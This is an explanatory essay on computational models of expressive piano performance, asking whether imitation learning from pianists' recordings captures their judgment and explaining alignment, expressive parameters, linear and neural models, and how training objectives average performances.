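# Does imitating an expert teach the expert's judgment? Evidence from models of expressive musical performance

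## Expert performance, tacit judgment and imitation learning

Expressive performance means playing a written piece with variations in timing, loudness and articulation that the score does not prescribe. Pianists learn it over years of practice, and few of them could fully explain what they do. Since the 1980s, researchers have built performance models, which are programs that take a score and generate these variations to produce a performance. Most recent models learn from recordings of skilled players.

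A program trained in this way may come to sound much like a pianist. It is harder to establish whether it has also acquired the pianist's evaluative judgment, meaning the ability to tell better from worse, including in cases nobody has demonstrated. It may have learned only regularities in the playing, which a program can copy without representing what makes the playing good. Teaching an AI system human values from examples of human behaviour raises the same problem, and there is usually far less to measure.

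### One bar of Bach

The fugue in F sharp major from the first book of Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* (BWV 858) opens with a single voice. The notation gives pitches and relative lengths, with four equal beats to the bar and a short rest at the start of the first beat. *The match file format* (Foscarin, Karystinaios and colleagues, 2022) includes a recording of this bar, with the notes a pianist struck paired with the notes in the score. The table compares that performance with a literal one at the same average speed. MIDI, the standard format in which computer-controlled pianos store key presses, gives each note a velocity from 0 to 127 that records how fast the player struck the key. Researchers use velocity as a stand-in for loudness.

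| Beat | Length if played literally | Length as played | Velocities of the written notes, as played |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.09 s | 1.13 s | 51, 56 |
| 3 | 1.09 s | 1.05 s | 55, 56, 55 |
| 4 | 1.09 s | 1.08 s | 58, 55 |

The opening note enters halfway through beat 1 with a velocity of 43, and the line gets louder from there. A literal performance would keep one velocity throughout. The pianist also joins the first four notes smoothly by holding each one 21 to 95 milliseconds past the start of the next, then releases each of the two quicker notes that follow by the time the next note sounds. A trill on beat 4 adds four notes that are not written out in the score, and one very short written note at the end of the bar is missing. The differences look trivial on paper, since the longest and shortest beats in the table are 75 milliseconds apart.

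Expressive parameters are the numbers that describe such variations. *Computational Models of Expressive Music Performance* (2018), a review of the field, lists tempo, timing, loudness and articulation as the usual ones for the piano. Tempo is the approximate speed of the music, which can drift within a piece. Timing is how far individual notes deviate from that local tempo. Listeners seem to hear the two separately. In an experiment cited in the review, people rated tracks of beats laid over expressive performances and preferred slightly smoothed beats to beats that fell exactly on the pianist's notes. Articulation is the ratio of a note's played length to its written length.

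*Learning to Predict Performance-induced Emotion Differences in Classical Piano Music* (2026) encodes each note by its beat period (the time per beat), velocity, timing and articulation ratio. A program can rebuild the performance unambiguously from these four values and the score. The values do not include the sustain pedal. The review reported no known system trained on recordings that had attempted pedalling by 2018. *Pianist Transformer* (2025) presents a more recent model and reports scores for pedalling, velocity, note duration and the interval between note onsets. Velocity is an imperfect measure of loudness because the relation between the two is not linear and changes from one piano to another.

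### Interpretation, planning and movement

The psychologist Caroline Palmer's 1997 survey, which the 2018 review uses as its framework, grouped research on performance under three headings that also describe what the player does. In interpretation, the player works out the piece's structure and emotional character. In planning, the player turns that understanding into specific choices, such as letting tempo and loudness rise and fall in an arch so that listeners hear the notes as one phrase. Movement is the physical execution. In the Bach bar, deciding which notes belong together would be interpretation, choosing to grow louder across them would be planning, and getting the fingers to do it evenly would be movement.

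*Computational Models of Expressive Music Performance* says that performance models deal "almost exclusively" with planning. It calls this focus too limited but adopts it because it reflects the models the field has built. Interpretation tends to come from outside the model. Several systems need a person to mark the phrases or the main melody in the score, and others assume that the highest notes are the melody. The reviewers knew of no autonomous system that worked out a piece's emotional character from the score and played accordingly. The models cover movement even less. For example, one well-known rule-based model adds random noise to imitate the small delays of human muscles.

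If a pianist lingers on a note because of a view about where the phrase is heading, a planning model receives the score and the lingering but not the view. It also receives no record of the pianist's practice, where much of the judging takes place. Chaffin and Logan (2006), who studied a concert pianist learning the last movement of Bach's *Italian Concerto*, describe how musicians constantly stop, back up and repeat as they practice, making split-second decisions throughout. Each repetition reflects a small judgment that the last attempt was not good enough, and the finished recording leaves these judgments out.

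### Knowing more than one can tell

A pianist can supply only part of what a recording lacks. In earlier experimental work, Palmer treated the choice of which melody or phrase to emphasise as conscious, but allowed that other intentions may be unconscious or automatic. Those other intentions are tacit, meaning that the player uses them reliably without being able to put them fully into words.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) popularized the idea in *Tacit Knowing*, starting from the remark that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist knows how to stay upright but may have no idea, or a wrong idea, of how it works. Polanyi argued that in any skill we rely on many particulars while attending to the whole they make up. We know the particulars only through what they contribute to that whole, and a player who turns full attention on them can no longer perform. He accepted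 that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, but a learner who has mastered these separately still has to find the knack of coordinating them. The velocities and beat lengths in the table above are a motion study of this kind.

Polanyi extended the account from doing to recognising. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook and still fail to spot it at the bedside, and a taxonomist needs years of practice to classify new insects. We recognise a familiar face at a glance, though any description we could give of it would fit millions of other people. An expert's sense of better and worse is a standard example of this kind of recognition because the distinctions are so fine. The essay *Connoisseurship* ties its subject to things of notable value "where the value in question admits of fine distinctions". In music, this sense is even harder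 to write down as rules. The 2018 review points out that a performance could follow every principle anyone has formulated and still fail to please, or defy them all and captivate.

Polanyi thought that people can learn tacit judgment by imitation. In a passage from *Personal Knowledge*, reproduced in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, an apprentice who watches and emulates a master picks up the rules of the craft without noticing, including rules the master could not state. If that held for machines, a model trained on enough fine playing would learn the judgment along with the notes. But Polanyi argued in the 1962 paper that teaching by example leaves a gap, which the pupil has to bridge by an intelligent effort, and that a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher was unable to say. A human apprentice starts with hearing, tastes and some idea of what music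 is for. Whether a training procedure does anything comparable to bridge the gap is an empirical question.

The reason to doubt that imitation teaches judgment comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. He observed that we don't call a well-regulated clock or a well-drilled circus seal intelligent, even though the clock keeps good time and the seal performs its tricks flawlessly. Their performances satisfy criteria, but an intelligent performer also applies criteria, and is ready to catch and correct lapses, build on successes and learn from the example of others. A performance model could likewise produce output that meets a pianist's standards bar after bar, with nothing in the program that corresponds to holding a standard.

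### Demonstrations and verdicts

Imitation learning trains a system to produce what an expert produced in the same situation. Here the situation is a passage in a score, and the system produces a set of expressive parameters. It learns from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of an expert doing the task, with no explanation of the expert's choices. A verdict is a different kind of evidence, in which an expert or listener says how good a performance is or that one performance is better than another.

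In the Bach bar, the demonstration records that beat 2 lasted 1.13 seconds and beat 3 lasted 1.05, but not whether the pianist wanted beat 2 longer, would have been as happy with the reverse, or never noticed. A verdict on two versions of the bar that differed only in those beats would help settle this. A verdict can also identify something as bad, which a collection of good performances never does directly.

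However, demonstrations do implicitly reflect the expert's judgment. Werner Goebl's *The Vienna 4x22 Piano Corpus* describes how twenty-two pianists, all advanced students or professors in Vienna, recorded four short excerpts by Chopin, Schubert and Mozart on a computer-controlled grand piano in a studio in early 1999. They received the scores several days beforehand, and each played complete takes until satisfied and agreed on a final version. Every recording in the collection is therefore one that the pianist preferred to the earlier takes. Inverse reinforcement learning uses preferences revealed by behaviour in this way to infer a rule for scoring outcomes. Ordinary imitation cannot learn from the comparison because the rejected takes are not in the collection.

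The pianists also did not choose everything in the takes they approved. TimeToAlign's guide *How to Load the Vienna 4x22 Corpus* reports that, across all twenty-two versions of the Chopin étude excerpt, whose score has 454 notes, 113 written notes have no match in the playing, or roughly one in ninety. One pianist omitted twenty. A few of these omissions may have been deliberate. A system designed only to reproduce what the expert did has no basis for treating a slip differently from an inspired choice.

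### Four tests

If a model's output can be good either because the model has learned the expert's judgment or because it has copied the surface of the expert's playing, listening to a few familiar pieces will not show which it has done. Four questions are more informative. Does the model play a piece well when its training included no performance of that piece? Do skilled listeners approve of the result? Can the model rank performances it did not produce? Does it distinguish the variations that matter from those a player is free to make either way?

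A model that plays an unseen piece well has no recording of it to copy, but it may still lack the expert's judgment. Some habits of good pianists, such as slowing down at the end of a phrase, suit much of the repertoire, and a program can apply them everywhere, including where a musician would not. The most informative tests therefore use pieces where the usual habit is wrong.

Researchers commonly measure how well a model performs by its reconstruction error, the numerical distance between its performance and a recorded human one. *Computational Models of Expressive Music Performance* argues that a piece has many valid performances, so choosing one as the target is arbitrary, and that a smaller error does not guarantee a better performance or even one that sounds more like the target. Someone therefore has to listen to the model's performance to judge its quality.

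Skilled listeners apply the right standard, and a model that they reject has clearly missed something. Their approval is weaker evidence than it seems, because they judge only the output. Ryle's clock would pass such a test, since it keeps good time without applying any criteria. Approval therefore shows that the model's playing satisfies the listeners' criteria in the pieces they heard, but it doesn't show whether the model has any criteria of its own.

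Ranking addresses that question directly by testing whether a model, given two recordings by other players, ranks the one experts prefer higher. Many models can already produce a score for this comparison, since a probabilistic model assigns a likelihood to any performance. But likelihood measures how typical a performance is of the training recordings, and a dull reading near the average of all pianists could easily score above a superb and unusual one. The test is therefore informative only on pairs where experts prefer the less typical recording. A model could also pass the test and still play badly, since judging well does not require playing well, as many human critics show.

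Distinguishing the variations that matter from those that don't is perhaps the hardest of the four. A simple error measure counts deviations of the same size equally wherever they fall, but listeners find some glaring and don't hear others. According to the 2018 review, a model of which errors people notice was out of reach at the time. *RenCon 2025* (2026), on a recent contest for performance models, reports that two systems that kept almost strictly to the written timing still finished in the middle of the ranking, and infers that a steady tempo is acceptable, or even preferable to badly chosen deviations. Entries with a wider spread of velocities tended to get higher scores from the audience. These are correlations across entries that differed in many other ways, so they prove little about any single parameter. Still, they suggest that leaving tempo alone may hurt a performance only modestly,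 while varying it in the wrong place may hurt it badly, a difference that distance from one human recording does not capture.

### Why the piano

Few expert skills leave as complete a record as piano playing. A pianist shapes a note mainly through when and how fast the key goes down, when it comes up, and the use of the pedals, and a computer-controlled piano records all of this. Performances on other instruments are harder to measure. For strings, a researcher may also need bow speed, and for both strings and winds it is debatable whether a note has a well-defined onset.

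Many experts also play the same piece from the same score, so the performer varies while the situation stays fixed. Their performances differ without any of them being wrong. TimeToAlign displays the lengths of six of the twenty-two performances of the Chopin excerpt, and these six range from about 75 to about 90 seconds. Each satisfied the professional who played it. A learner that treats any one of them as the correct answer will count the other five as mistakes, and a learner that averages them will produce a performance nobody gave. If the task had only one right answer, it would be much harder to tell whether a learner had copied that answer or knew why it was right.

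The data's weakness is its small quantity. *The Batik-plays-Mozart Corpus* (2023) describes the ASAP collection as the most extensive of its kind, with 1,068 performances matched to 222 scores, an average of fewer than five per score. The Vienna recordings include twenty-two performances of each excerpt, but only four excerpts.

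## How a model learns to play from recorded performances

A computer-controlled piano records every key press, but not which written note the player meant to play. Before a program can learn how pianists treat a score, someone has to pair each key press with a note in the score, a step called alignment. The program then converts the paired notes into expressive parameters, describes each written note by a list of numbers called score features, and fits a function that predicts the parameters from the features. To play a new piece, it computes the features of the new score, applies the function, and turns the predicted parameters back into key presses.

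People make choices at each of these steps, and some of those choices are musical. An expert's judgment can therefore enter a performance model from sources other than the recordings.

### Pairing played notes with written ones

Mistakes in alignment can ruin a model. *VirtuosoNet* (Jeong, Kwon and colleagues, 2019) describes a system trained on 1,052 performances of 226 pieces. The performances came from a competition that records its entrants on computer-controlled pianos, and most of the scores came from MuseScore, a website where volunteers transcribe music. The alignment algorithm allowed for missing notes, extra notes and notes struck out of order, but it failed to match 131,095 of about 3.5 million played notes.

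The researchers then threw out another 114,914 matches that looked wrong, such as a note that sounded before its predecessor in the score, or one note of a chord far away from the rest. This removed only about 3 per cent of the notes, but the standard deviation of the timing deviations fell from 7.369 quarter notes to 0.053. Without the filter, the model's timing was so noisy that the correct rhythm was impossible to hear. However, the filter could also remove correctly matched notes if a pianist deliberately spread a chord very widely.

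Jeong and colleagues also deleted hidden tempo and loudness marks that some volunteers had added to the scores to make the computer playback more expressive. They checked by hand whether each pianist had taken the repeats.

An older collection has a different problem, because its scores may not match the edition the pianist used. Nikita Magaloff played almost all of Chopin's solo piano music in a series of concerts in Vienna in 1989, on a Bösendorfer grand that recorded every key press. Researchers scanned the printed scores, converted them with software that reads musical notation, and corrected the results by hand. Grachten and Widmer, in *Linear basis models for prediction and analysis of musical expression* (2012), could not establish which edition Magaloff had used, so a crescendo in the score given to the program may be missing from his.

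Cancino Chacón (2018), in *Computational Modeling of Expressive Music Performance*, gives the sizes of the Magaloff collection and two similar collections of Mozart and Beethoven, each by a single pianist. The table compares these three with later, larger collections and with the Vienna recordings described earlier.

| Collection | Players | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna 4x22 | 22 advanced students and professors | 4 excerpts, 88 performances |
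| Magaloff/Chopin | Nikita Magaloff | over 150 pieces, over 300,000 notes, almost 10 hours |
| Batik/Mozart | Roland Batik | 37 pieces, about 100,000 notes, nearly 4 hours |
| Zeilinger/Beethoven | Clemens Zeilinger | 29 movements, over 70,000 notes, just over 3 hours |
| ASAP | various | 222 scores, 1,068 performances |
| VirtuosoNet's training collection | competition pianists | 226 pieces, 1,052 performances, about 3.5 million notes |
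| ATEPP | 49 well-known pianists | about 1,000 hours |

ATEPP, released in 2022, is much larger than the others because its makers used software to transcribe ordinary audio recordings into key presses. Its data is somewhat less accurate, since the software estimates the key presses that a computer-controlled piano measures directly.

The Magaloff collection covers a wide range of music but has only one performance of each piece, so a program cannot separate what suits the music from what Magaloff happened to like. The Vienna collection has multiple performances of each excerpt to compare, but too few excerpts to teach a program how playing depends on the score.

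### From key presses to expressive parameters

Once the notes are paired, a few formulas produce the parameters. These versions are Cancino Chacón's. Let sₖ be the position of a note or chord in the score, in beats, and tₖ the time in seconds at which the pianist played it. For a chord, tₖ is the average over its notes.

beat period = (tₖ₊₁ − tₖ) / (sₖ₊₁ − sₖ)

timing deviation of a note = tₖ − (time at which that note began)

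articulation of a note = log₂ [played duration / (written duration × beat period)]

The thesis gives a two-bar example that opens with a C major chord lasting one beat. The pianist played the chord's three notes, from bottom to top, at 0.24, 0.23 and 0.21 seconds, and the next note at 0.73 seconds. The chord's average time is 0.227 seconds, so the beat period is about 0.50 seconds, or roughly 119 beats per minute. The top note came about 15 milliseconds before the average, and the bottom note about 15 milliseconds after it. The three notes lasted 0.60, 0.33 and 0.75 seconds, or about 1.2, 0.65 and 1.5 times their written length at that tempo. A base-2 logarithm converts these ratios to a scale where double the written length is +1 and half is −1.

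The basis-function models then divide each beat period by the average for the whole performance and take the logarithm again. They learn where a pianist speeds up and slows down, but someone has to supply the overall tempo of a new piece. VirtuosoNet predicts the overall tempo as well.

The formulas also determine by definition whether a late note counts as a timing deviation or a tempo change. When a note sounds alone, it is its own average, so its timing deviation is always zero and any lateness counts as a change of tempo. A single delayed note in an unaccompanied melody therefore appears as one slow beat followed by one fast beat, although a listener might hear a steady pulse with one late note. Some later systems smooth the tempo curve first and treat what remains as timing, but this works badly at phrase boundaries, where the tempo can change abruptly. Nobody can tell from the recording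 which description is right, and Cancino Chacón calls the choice of parameters a "theory-laden activity".

### Describing the score

In the basis-function models that Grachten and Widmer introduced, each feature is a function that assigns a number to every note in the score. The simplest features are binary, such as one that is 1 for notes marked staccato and 0 for all others. Features for loudness markings have one of three shapes. A *forte* is a step that stays at 1 until the next marking of its kind. An accent such as *fz* is a spike on the notes it applies to. A crescendo is a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 over its written length and then stays at 1 until the next marked loudness level.

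Later versions added each note's position in the bar and a computer-generated harmonic analysis. By the time Cancino Chacón used the method to predict Magaloff's tempo, it had 220 features.

The original model predicts each parameter as a weighted sum of the features. Suppose that there are only three: the note's height in semitones above middle C, whether it falls on the first beat of a bar, and how close it is to the end of a phrase, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose also that training has produced these weights, which are invented for the example:

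velocity = 50 + 1 × height + 6 × first beat − 12 × phrase ending

tempo value = −0.05 + 0 × height + 0.05 × first beat + 0.30 × phrase ending

The tempo value is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the beat period to its average. If the average beat lasts 0.60 seconds, the predicted beat lasts 0.60 × 2^(tempo value) seconds. The last four notes of a descending phrase, one to a beat, then come out as follows.

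| Note | Height | First beat | Phrase ending | Predicted velocity | Predicted beat length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, beat 2 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 0.58 s |
| A, beat 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 59 | 0.58 s |
| G, beat 4 | 7 | 0 | 0.5 | 51 | 0.64 s |
| E, beat 1 of the next bar | 4 | 1 | 1 | 48 | 0.74 s |

For the final E, the velocity is 50 + 4 + 6 − 12 = 48. Its tempo value is −0.05 + 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.30, which gives 0.60 × 2^0.30 ≈ 0.74 seconds. The phrase gets quieter and slower as it ends, roughly as a pianist might play it.

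Training chooses the weights. If the pianist had played these notes at velocities of 64, 59, 50 and 47, the errors would be 2, 0, −1 and −1, and their squares would sum to 6. Least squares finds the weights that make this sum as small as possible over every note in the collection. With the features in a table Φ, one row per note, and the recorded values in a list t, the best weights are w = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀt. Squaring the errors also pulls predictions towards the average of the performances, which matters a lot when pianists disagree.

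To play the piece, the program runs the formulas in reverse. It places the first note at time zero and finds each later position by adding the predicted beat period times the number of beats in between. It then shifts each note by its timing deviation and calculates how long to hold it.

### What the weights pick up

The model in the example slows down at every phrase ending because of a single number, 0.30. A teacher can usually persuade a musician not to slow down where the music should press on. Correcting the model would require a feature that marks such places and enough recordings in which pianists play them differently from other phrase endings.

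A weight can also reflect a coincidence in the data. Cancino Chacón fits a small model to the two-bar example, using only pitch and the *forte* marking as features. Under a *forte*, the fitted weights raise the velocity by 41, as expected, but oddly they also lower the tempo by 18.1 beats per minute. The *forte* covers just four notes, and two of them form the final chord, which the pianist played slowly. The model has no feature for the end of the excerpt, so the *forte* weight captured the slowing instead.

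More data would correct an accident like that, but it would not remove a coincidence found throughout the repertoire. Grachten and Widmer tested how well their features predicted Magaloff's loudness in pieces left out of training. They measured R², the share of the variation in a performance that the predictions account for. Always guessing the average scores 0. Chopin's loudness markings alone scored 0.02 and pitch alone scored 0.15, even though the markings are instructions for how loudly to play.

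Grachten and Widmer favour the explanation that Magaloff played high notes louder to bring out the melody, which is usually on top. They also considered whether he was striking high notes harder because they sound weaker on the piano, but rejected this because on the Bösendorfer, notes around the C above middle C are louder than lower ones at the same velocity. If the melody explanation is right, Magaloff was judging which line a listener should follow, while the model learned to play high notes loudly. In most of Chopin, both approaches emphasise the same notes, but when the melody moves to the left hand, this model would tend to emphasise the accompaniment.

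Grachten and Widmer describe their framework as a tool for analysing artefacts "rather than the process that led to these artifacts".

### Adding context

A weighted sum treats each feature separately. A crescendo affects its predictions in the same way whatever came before, and shuffling the notes would not change those predictions as long as each note kept its features. Neural networks can model interactions between features and take the order of the notes into account.

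In 2017, Cancino-Chacón, Gadermaier and colleagues compared linear and non-linear models on piano and orchestral recordings. The non-linear models were more accurate and captured interactions between features that the linear ones could not. In an example from Chopin in the thesis, a linear model and a network respond almost identically to a crescendo on its own. When the crescendo follows a diminuendo, as in a brief dip and recovery, the network's response is much smaller and smoother, while the linear model's is unchanged. Using a network instead of a linear model raised R² from 0.171 to 0.195 on Magaloff's loudness and from 0.197 to 0.266 on Zeilinger's Beethoven.

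That network still predicted each note on its own. A recurrent network moves through the score in order and carries along a set of numbers, its hidden state, which it updates at each position:

hₖ = σ(A xₖ + B hₖ₋₁ + c)

Here xₖ holds the features at the current position, hₖ₋₁ is the previous hidden state, σ is a simple non-linear function, and training sets the values of A, B and c. Because each state depends on the one before, the prediction can reflect everything earlier in the piece. Cancino Chacón used a bidirectional version, in which a second chain of hidden states runs backwards from the end. Pianists prepare for what is coming, so the model needs access to later music too.

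The gain was largest for tempo. On Magaloff's recordings, again in pieces left out of training, R² was 0.026 for the linear model, 0.060 for a network without context and 0.136 for the recurrent network. All three used the same features, so the improvement came from using context and combining the features more freely. Most of the variation remained unexplained, presumably in part because Magaloff made some choices during the performance that can't be predicted from the score.

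Cancino Chacón also measured how a marking changed the predicted tempo around it. A fermata, the sign for holding a note beyond its written length, lengthened the note itself, as expected, and progressively slowed the notes leading up to it. No feature described an approach to a fermata, so the network had learned this pattern from the performances. The network also shortened long notes slightly and lengthened their neighbours, which softens rhythmic contrasts. Earlier researchers had observed the same habit in human performers.

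### Several renderings of one score

Unlike the models described so far, which produce one performance for each score, VirtuosoNet was designed to produce many, and to keep an interpretation coherent over longer passages.

The model's first part processes the score at three levels, with one recurrent network for the notes, a second for summaries of each beat, and a third for summaries of each bar. The model makes these summaries using attention, which means that each is a weighted average of the level below, with weights learned in training. It computes several such averages at once so that different ones can emphasise different notes. An optional module takes a similar approach to the output, predicting the tempo and average loudness of each bar before the main network predicts how to play each note. Without something like this, a model can shape each note plausibly and still fail to build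 a long crescendo or set a quiet section against a loud one.

The variety comes from a latent variable, which in this case is a list of 16 numbers that stands for the style of a whole performance. It solves a problem in the training data. When several pianists play the same piece, the network receives identical input each time and has to produce different output. During training, a second network called the encoder therefore reads the actual performance and compresses it into the 16 numbers. The part that generates the performance receives these numbers along with the score, so it has some indication of which version to reproduce. Training minimises

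reconstruction error + β × (distance of the encoder's output from a standard bell curve)

The second term keeps the styles in a known range, so that numbers drawn at random from the bell curve usually represent a plausible style. Jeong and colleagues started β at zero and raised it slowly to 0.02, because otherwise the network may learn to ignore the style numbers. To play a new score, the system either draws 16 random numbers, which give a different rendering with each draw, or takes them from a performance of another piece.

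On 109 performances of 21 pieces held back for testing, the reconstruction error for tempo fell from 0.400 with a plain recurrent network to 0.269 with the three-level design, and to 0.220 with the bar-level module added. Guessing the average every time would score about 1 on this scale. The error for velocity also fell, from 0.673 to 0.607 and then 0.532, but the bar-level module made articulation worse. These figures somewhat overstate how well the system would play on its own, because the encoder received the target performance and passed on a summary of it.

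Other researchers have varied the design. *Graph Neural Network for Music Score Data and Modeling Expressive Piano Performance* (Jeong, Kwon and colleagues, 2019) replaced the sequence of notes with a network of connected notes, because notes in a piano score often sound together. *Sketching the Expression* (2022) used two latent variables, one of which the encoder infers from the performance without using the score.

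A latent variable lets a model represent the fact that good pianists differ, but it does not rank them. Its values record how performances differ in style, and a random draw is most likely to produce a style near the middle of the range, which may not be the best.

### Where a musician's judgment comes in

The phrase-ending feature in the worked example requires someone to know where phrases end. Scores rarely mark this, so some systems need a person to do it. Others listed in *Computational Models of Expressive Music Performance*, including a probabilistic model called YQX, use musicologist Eugene Narmour's theory of how listeners expect a melody to continue. The model learns how much pianists slow down at phrase endings after a theorist has decided that phrase endings matter.

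Researchers can also add their own judgment to a model by listening to its output. Grachten and Widmer used a curve to relate pitch to loudness and had to decide how flexible to make it. When they listened to the results, a simpler curve overemphasised high notes, so they chose a more flexible one. The model therefore reflected their judgment in a small way, although it officially learned only from demonstrations.

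Expert verdicts play a much larger part in the KTH model, a set of performance rules that researchers in Stockholm have developed since the 1980s. They would write a rule, generate performances with it, and revise it in response to expert musicians' verdicts on the results. Because the experts could reject what they disliked, the rules in one respect contain more expert judgment than a trained network does, even though they were not learned from recordings.

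A theorist's distinctions do not always help a model predict a performance. Grachten and Widmer added features from Narmour's theory that measure how strongly a melody seems to come to rest. In the version of their model with one set of weights for all pieces, these features made almost no difference on pieces left out of training. Cancino Chacón tried separate features for crescendos in different contexts, such as one leading from soft to fairly loud. These improved the fit to four pieces used in training, but on new pieces they were no better than the plain markings. Cancino Chacón suggests that there may have been too few examples of each kind of crescendo to learn from.

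The alternative is to let the program find its own features. The 2018 review describes two systems from 2014 that started from a piano roll, a grid with pitch on one axis and time on the other. A neural network learned recurring patterns of notes from the grid, without any musical labels, and a linear model then related these patterns to loudness. With this approach, nobody has to define a phrase or a melody. But a piano roll contains no crescendos or slurs, so Cancino Chacón proposes combining learned features with the written markings.

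VirtuosoNet falls between the two approaches. Its designers chose the inputs, including pitch, duration, slurs and loudness markings, and marked where beats and bars begin, but they did not mark which notes carry the melody. Jeong and colleagues found that one set of attention weights concentrated on melody notes and another on the bass and harmony.

The network had learned a distinction that musicians care about. This improves on a rule that high notes are loud, since a network that can locate the melody may be able to follow it into the left hand. But training kept the distinction because it helped predict what the recorded pianists did. If those pianists had shared a bad habit, features that predicted the habit would have been just as useful.

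## What the training objective rewards

The training objective is the number that training minimizes or maximizes. For the weighted-sum models described above, it is the squared error, so these models can learn about good playing only by reducing that error.

### Squared error and the average

Suppose that many pianists play the same passage. At one beat, half of them linger for 1.3 seconds and the other half press on and take 0.9. The model receives the same score features every time, so it has to predict a single length x for all of them. Its average squared error is

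½(1.3 − x)² + ½(0.9 − x)² = (x − 1.1)² + 0.04

Suppose half the pianists hold a beat for 0.9 seconds and the other half hold it for 1.3 seconds. A model trained to minimize mean squared error learns a beat of 1.1 seconds, which none of the pianists plays. Its error is 0.04. Copying one group exactly would double the error to 0.08, because the model would be off by 0.4 seconds half the time.

For any set of recordings, the average squared error of a prediction is the variance of the recorded values plus the squared distance between the prediction and their mean. The model can't change the variance, so it minimizes the error by predicting the mean recorded value of all the notes that share the same features.

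Averaging can also erase expression altogether. Suppose half the pianists play two successive beats as 1.3 and 0.9 seconds, and the other half play them as 0.9 and 1.3. Both groups vary the tempo, but each beat averages 1.1 seconds, so the averaged performance has a steady tempo.

Training on a single pianist's recordings doesn't prevent this averaging. Magaloff recorded each piece once, but he played many passages differently even though the model's inputs for them are similar, and the model averages over those passages. When a least-squares model is well calibrated, the variance of its predictions is R² times the variance of the playing. The recurrent network that predicted Magaloff's tempo reached an R² of 0.136, so if it were well calibrated, the standard deviation of its predicted tempo would be about 37 per cent of his. A researcher can scale up the predictions to restore the range,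 but someone then has to decide how expressive the playing should be.

Absolute error, another common measure, adds up the sizes of the differences without squaring them. In the one-beat example, every prediction between 0.9 and 1.3 seconds has the same average error of 0.2. If 60 per cent of the pianists linger, the best prediction becomes 1.3 seconds. A model trained this way follows the majority at each note, but those choices may still combine into a performance that nobody gave.

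### When the average sounds good

An average performance can nevertheless please listeners. *Music Performance Research at the Millennium* (Gabrielsson, 2003) describes two experiments on this that the psychologist Bruno Repp published in 1997. One used an average of 11 student performances of Schumann's *Träumerei*. The other used an average of 30 synthesised performances, differing in timing and tempo, of an excerpt from Chopin's Étude in E major. Listeners compared each average with the individual versions and judged it best or among the best for quality, but found it lacking in individuality. Performances that ranked higher for quality tended to be rated lower for individuality.

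Wöllner (2013), in *How to quantify individuality in music performance?*, adds that the listeners were experienced, and reports that Repp averaged only the timing and kept everything else the same. Goebl (1999), in *Analysis of piano performance*, says Repp averaged loudness too. The difference matters a little, because averaging only the timing leaves more of a human performance intact.

Goebl averaged the timing, loudness and small gaps between the notes of a chord across the twenty-two Vienna recordings of each of the two Chopin excerpts, and supplied the articulation and pedalling himself. He judged the results himself, without a panel of listeners, and found them acceptable and accurate but not very individual, and a bit monotonous in phrasing and tempo. He thought averaging made sense here because the pianists were so alike. A statistical search for shared patterns found only one strong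 one.

Pianists do not always agree that closely. Repp analysed the first five bars of the same étude in 115 commercial recordings made between 1927 and 1995. According to Gabrielsson, Repp found four main timing strategies. Few pianists used only one, and most combined several and added habits of their own. The average of players who combine the same strategies may sound like another such combination. If the players fell into two opposed camps, as in the one-beat example, both camps might reject the average.

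Wöllner cites studies in which people preferred averaged faces and voices. One explanation is that people build mental prototypes from the examples they meet, and find things close to a prototype easier to process and therefore more attractive. But when he and colleagues averaged the movements of twelve orchestral conductors, people found the individual conductors more expressive. They tapped along with the averaged conductor more accurately, but did not rate its quality significantly higher.

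Repp's results mean that a model could get good quality ratings just by learning the average of the pianists' performances. Averaging tends to cancel slips and personal quirks and keep what the pianists had in common, including a good deal of shared judgment about how the piece should go. The model can benefit from this without being able to tell better performances from worse ones.

In the Chopin experiment, the average of the expert performances was rated highest for quality, yet most of the individual experts ranked below the students. Gabrielsson reports one suggestion that the experts deliberately distorted the timing to give a very familiar piece an unexpected shape, even if this made it somewhat less beautiful in the conventional sense. If that is right, training on squared error treats some of the experts' most considered decisions as noise.

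Repp's averages were also better than a trained model is likely to produce. He averaged many performances of one passage, note by note. A model playing a new piece has no performances of it to average, so it relies on what pianists did in other passages with similar features. The result is a much cruder kind of average, which Repp did not play to his listeners.

### Keeping the alternatives apart

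A model can avoid the compromise of 1.1 seconds by predicting how probable each beat length is. Training then maximises the likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to what the pianists played. This doesn't help if the model can only use a bell curve of fixed width, because maximising the likelihood is then the same as minimising squared error, and the curve centres on 1.1 again.

It does help if the model can give separate probabilities to separate lengths, much as a language model does with words. Let q be the probability it gives to 1.3 seconds and 1 − q the probability it gives to 0.9. Training minimises

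−½ log q − ½ log(1 − q)

which is smallest at q = ½. A random draw from the trained model is then 1.3 seconds half the time and 0.9 the other half, and never 1.1. A model that generates beats in order, taking earlier ones into account, can also learn that a long first beat goes with a short second one.

The model scores best when the probability it assigns to a way of playing equals the share of pianists who played that way. If one pianist in ten rushes the beat out of nerves, the best model rushes it one time in ten. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this property in *MAJEPPA*. They trained a model on about 4,000 recordings, from beginners' practice sessions to virtuoso concerts, labeled with six levels of expertise. Part of the objective was next-token prediction, in which the model predicts each event in a performance from the events before it, and from this it learned to generate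 playing at various skill levels. This part of the objective scores a faithful imitation of a beginner as highly as a faithful imitation of a virtuoso, and labels supplied by people distinguish the two.

A researcher could make a likelihood-trained model play only its most probable versions. That would filter out rare good ideas along with rare slips.

A latent variable such as VirtuosoNet's is another way to separate the alternatives. If one of the style numbers distinguishes pianists who linger from those who press on, the model can learn to predict 1.3 for one setting of that number and 0.9 for the other, even when trained with squared error.

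Flow matching is a newer method, in which a network turns random numbers into a performance by moving them a little at a time. For a single beat, training works as follows:

1. Draw a random number z from a bell curve centred on zero, and a recorded beat length y.
2. Pick a point on the straight line between them, (1 − t)z + ty, where t is somewhere between 0 and 1.
3. Train the network to predict the direction of travel, y − z, from the point and from t, using squared error.

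Early on, a point could end at either beat length, so the network predicts the average direction, towards 1.1. Later, the point's position shows which length it will reach, and the paths divide. In this example, starting numbers above zero end at 1.3 and those below zero end at 0.9. The network still averages, but it averages directions of travel instead of beat lengths, and the finished beats match ones that pianists played.

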